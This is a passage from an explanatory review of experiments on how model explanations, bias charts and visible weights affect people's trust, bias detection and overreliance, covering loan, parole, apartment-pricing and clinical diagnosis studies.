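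To check that this was causal, they changed one thing at a time. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding printed values to a chart that lacked them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
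| Redesigning the chart to make bias less obvious | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two rows are encouraging because people's trust moved in the right direction. The last row is worrying because a busier chart made people trust the model more, even though it was as unfair as before and they understood it almost equally well.

People had trouble reading charts that show each input's effect as a curve, as plots of additive models do. People who saw these curves scored 23.9 on understanding, compared with 41.2 for people who saw LIME's bars, and they perceived the least bias and trusted the model most. Understanding improved when the researchers added printed values to the curves, so the curves are readable in principle, but people without training may need help to read them.

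Personal interest had a larger effect than any of the changes in the table. People trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan, or when they agreed that it should refuse them (d = 1.26). This suggests that people whom a biased model favours may be poor judges of it.

Sex bias is also easy to spot, while bias through a proxy would attract less attention. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory simply because its inputs included sex or age.

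### Telling people about the bias directly

Another approach is to show the model's bias next to each recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to invented candidates based on the Broward County records that ProPublica used. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was and which inputs caused the bias. The researchers generated the charts from random numbers, with as many high-bias as low-bias examples.

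The study measured how much each person's rate of denying parole differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. These gaps shrank when the AI gave recommendations, and shrank again with the charts. However, small samples produce larger gaps by chance, and each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The last column of the table shows the average gap for a person who decides every case by tossing a coin.

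| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 points | 22.9 points | 27.3 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 18.8 points | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 11.7 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues simulated their design beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions did not significantly affect the results. But the coin-toss figures match the gaps by race so closely that the charts may have had no effect. The share of correct decisions was also about 60% in all three conditions.

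### The apartment with three bathrooms

In all the studies so far, at least part of the model was hidden from the participants. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed people an entire model, and this made them worse at catching its large mistakes. Defenders of readable models will find this evidence harder to answer.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model that added up weighted inputs. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. Some also saw the model's weights, while others saw the model as a black box. The model used either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or all eight.

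The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This worked well for ordinary apartments. But the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model valued at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. A person who noticed this should have given an estimate much lower than the model's.

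| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on unusual apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the model less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | People corrected the model less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw an alert about unusual apartments | People corrected the model less, but only without the alert |

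Seeing the weights did help people predict what the two-input model would say. It did not lead them to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. In the third experiment the researchers measured this as

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-input model's weights and people who saw the eight-input model as a black box.

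The first two experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People given a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one, and those who saw the model's weights did worst.

### Why the weights got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the numbers took up people's attention, so they overlooked the extra bathrooms. The second applies to the first two experiments, where people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. People who could see the weights guessed it well, which left them with too high a price in mind. People with the black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a low price and kept their own estimates low.

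The fourth experiment tested the first cause. It dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still did worse. When the researchers displayed a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights was no longer significant. The difference disappeared for one of the two unusual apartments but was uncertain for the other (p = 0.10), so the alert may not have removed the whole effect.

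The researchers call the problem information overload. The term fits the eight-input model, whose visible version produced the worst results in the first two experiments. It fits the fourth experiment less well, and "distraction" may be a better word, because that experiment used only the two-input model, which has just two weights to read.

A person or another program must recognise an unusual case before an alert can be shown. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to do this. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the prediction, as in the third experiment, and hiding the weights until people ask for them.

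Other experiments support the idea that people correct a model when its mistake is easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) used an AI that solved mazes, sometimes by passing through a wall. People relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation highlighted where it crossed the wall. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, which used an invented medical task, found that general warnings can help too.

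Using a model on one case is different from examining the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the weights and could "easily see" that the model would overvalue bathrooms. They add that this flaw would have been harder to find in a black box. The doctors who explained the asthma rule were also considering the rule itself, not treating a patient. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that a visible formula protects people who use it case by case, but little reason to doubt that it helps someone who checks the model beforehand.

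### Doctors and biased predictions

The apartment experiments used members of the public on a single task, and experts might do better. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in JAMA in 2023. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, some of them with help from a deliberately biased AI.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a normal AI with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points, while biased predictions without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased predictions helped little, as accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The explanations should have revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that they highlighted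 irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

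Expertise can also mislead. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that computer science students based their trust on whether an explanation accurately described the model, while doctors based theirs on whether it agreed with what they already knew, without first checking its accuracy. This habit would help a doctor question a rule that asthma is protective, but not a fairwashed explanation, which gives sensible reasons for a model that works in some other way.

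Explanations also add little when the AI is mostly right. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses. Adding a list of the inputs that most affected the AI's suggestion influenced them no more than the suggestion alone. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations changed their prescriptions.

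In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology a concept bottleneck model for diagnosing skin cancer. This kind of model let them change its score for any visible sign, such as "plaque" or "scale", and see the diagnosis update. The model was right on 70% of the images in the study.

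On images where clinicians changed a score, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Where they did not, they agreed 81.8% of the time, which is more often than the model was right. Clinicians who experimented with the scores were about as accurate (78.6%) as the others (78.0%), though with only 12 participants the study could have missed a modest benefit. Agreeing with a model about as often as it is right helps only if people disagree when it is wrong, and these clinicians had no sure way to identify those cases.
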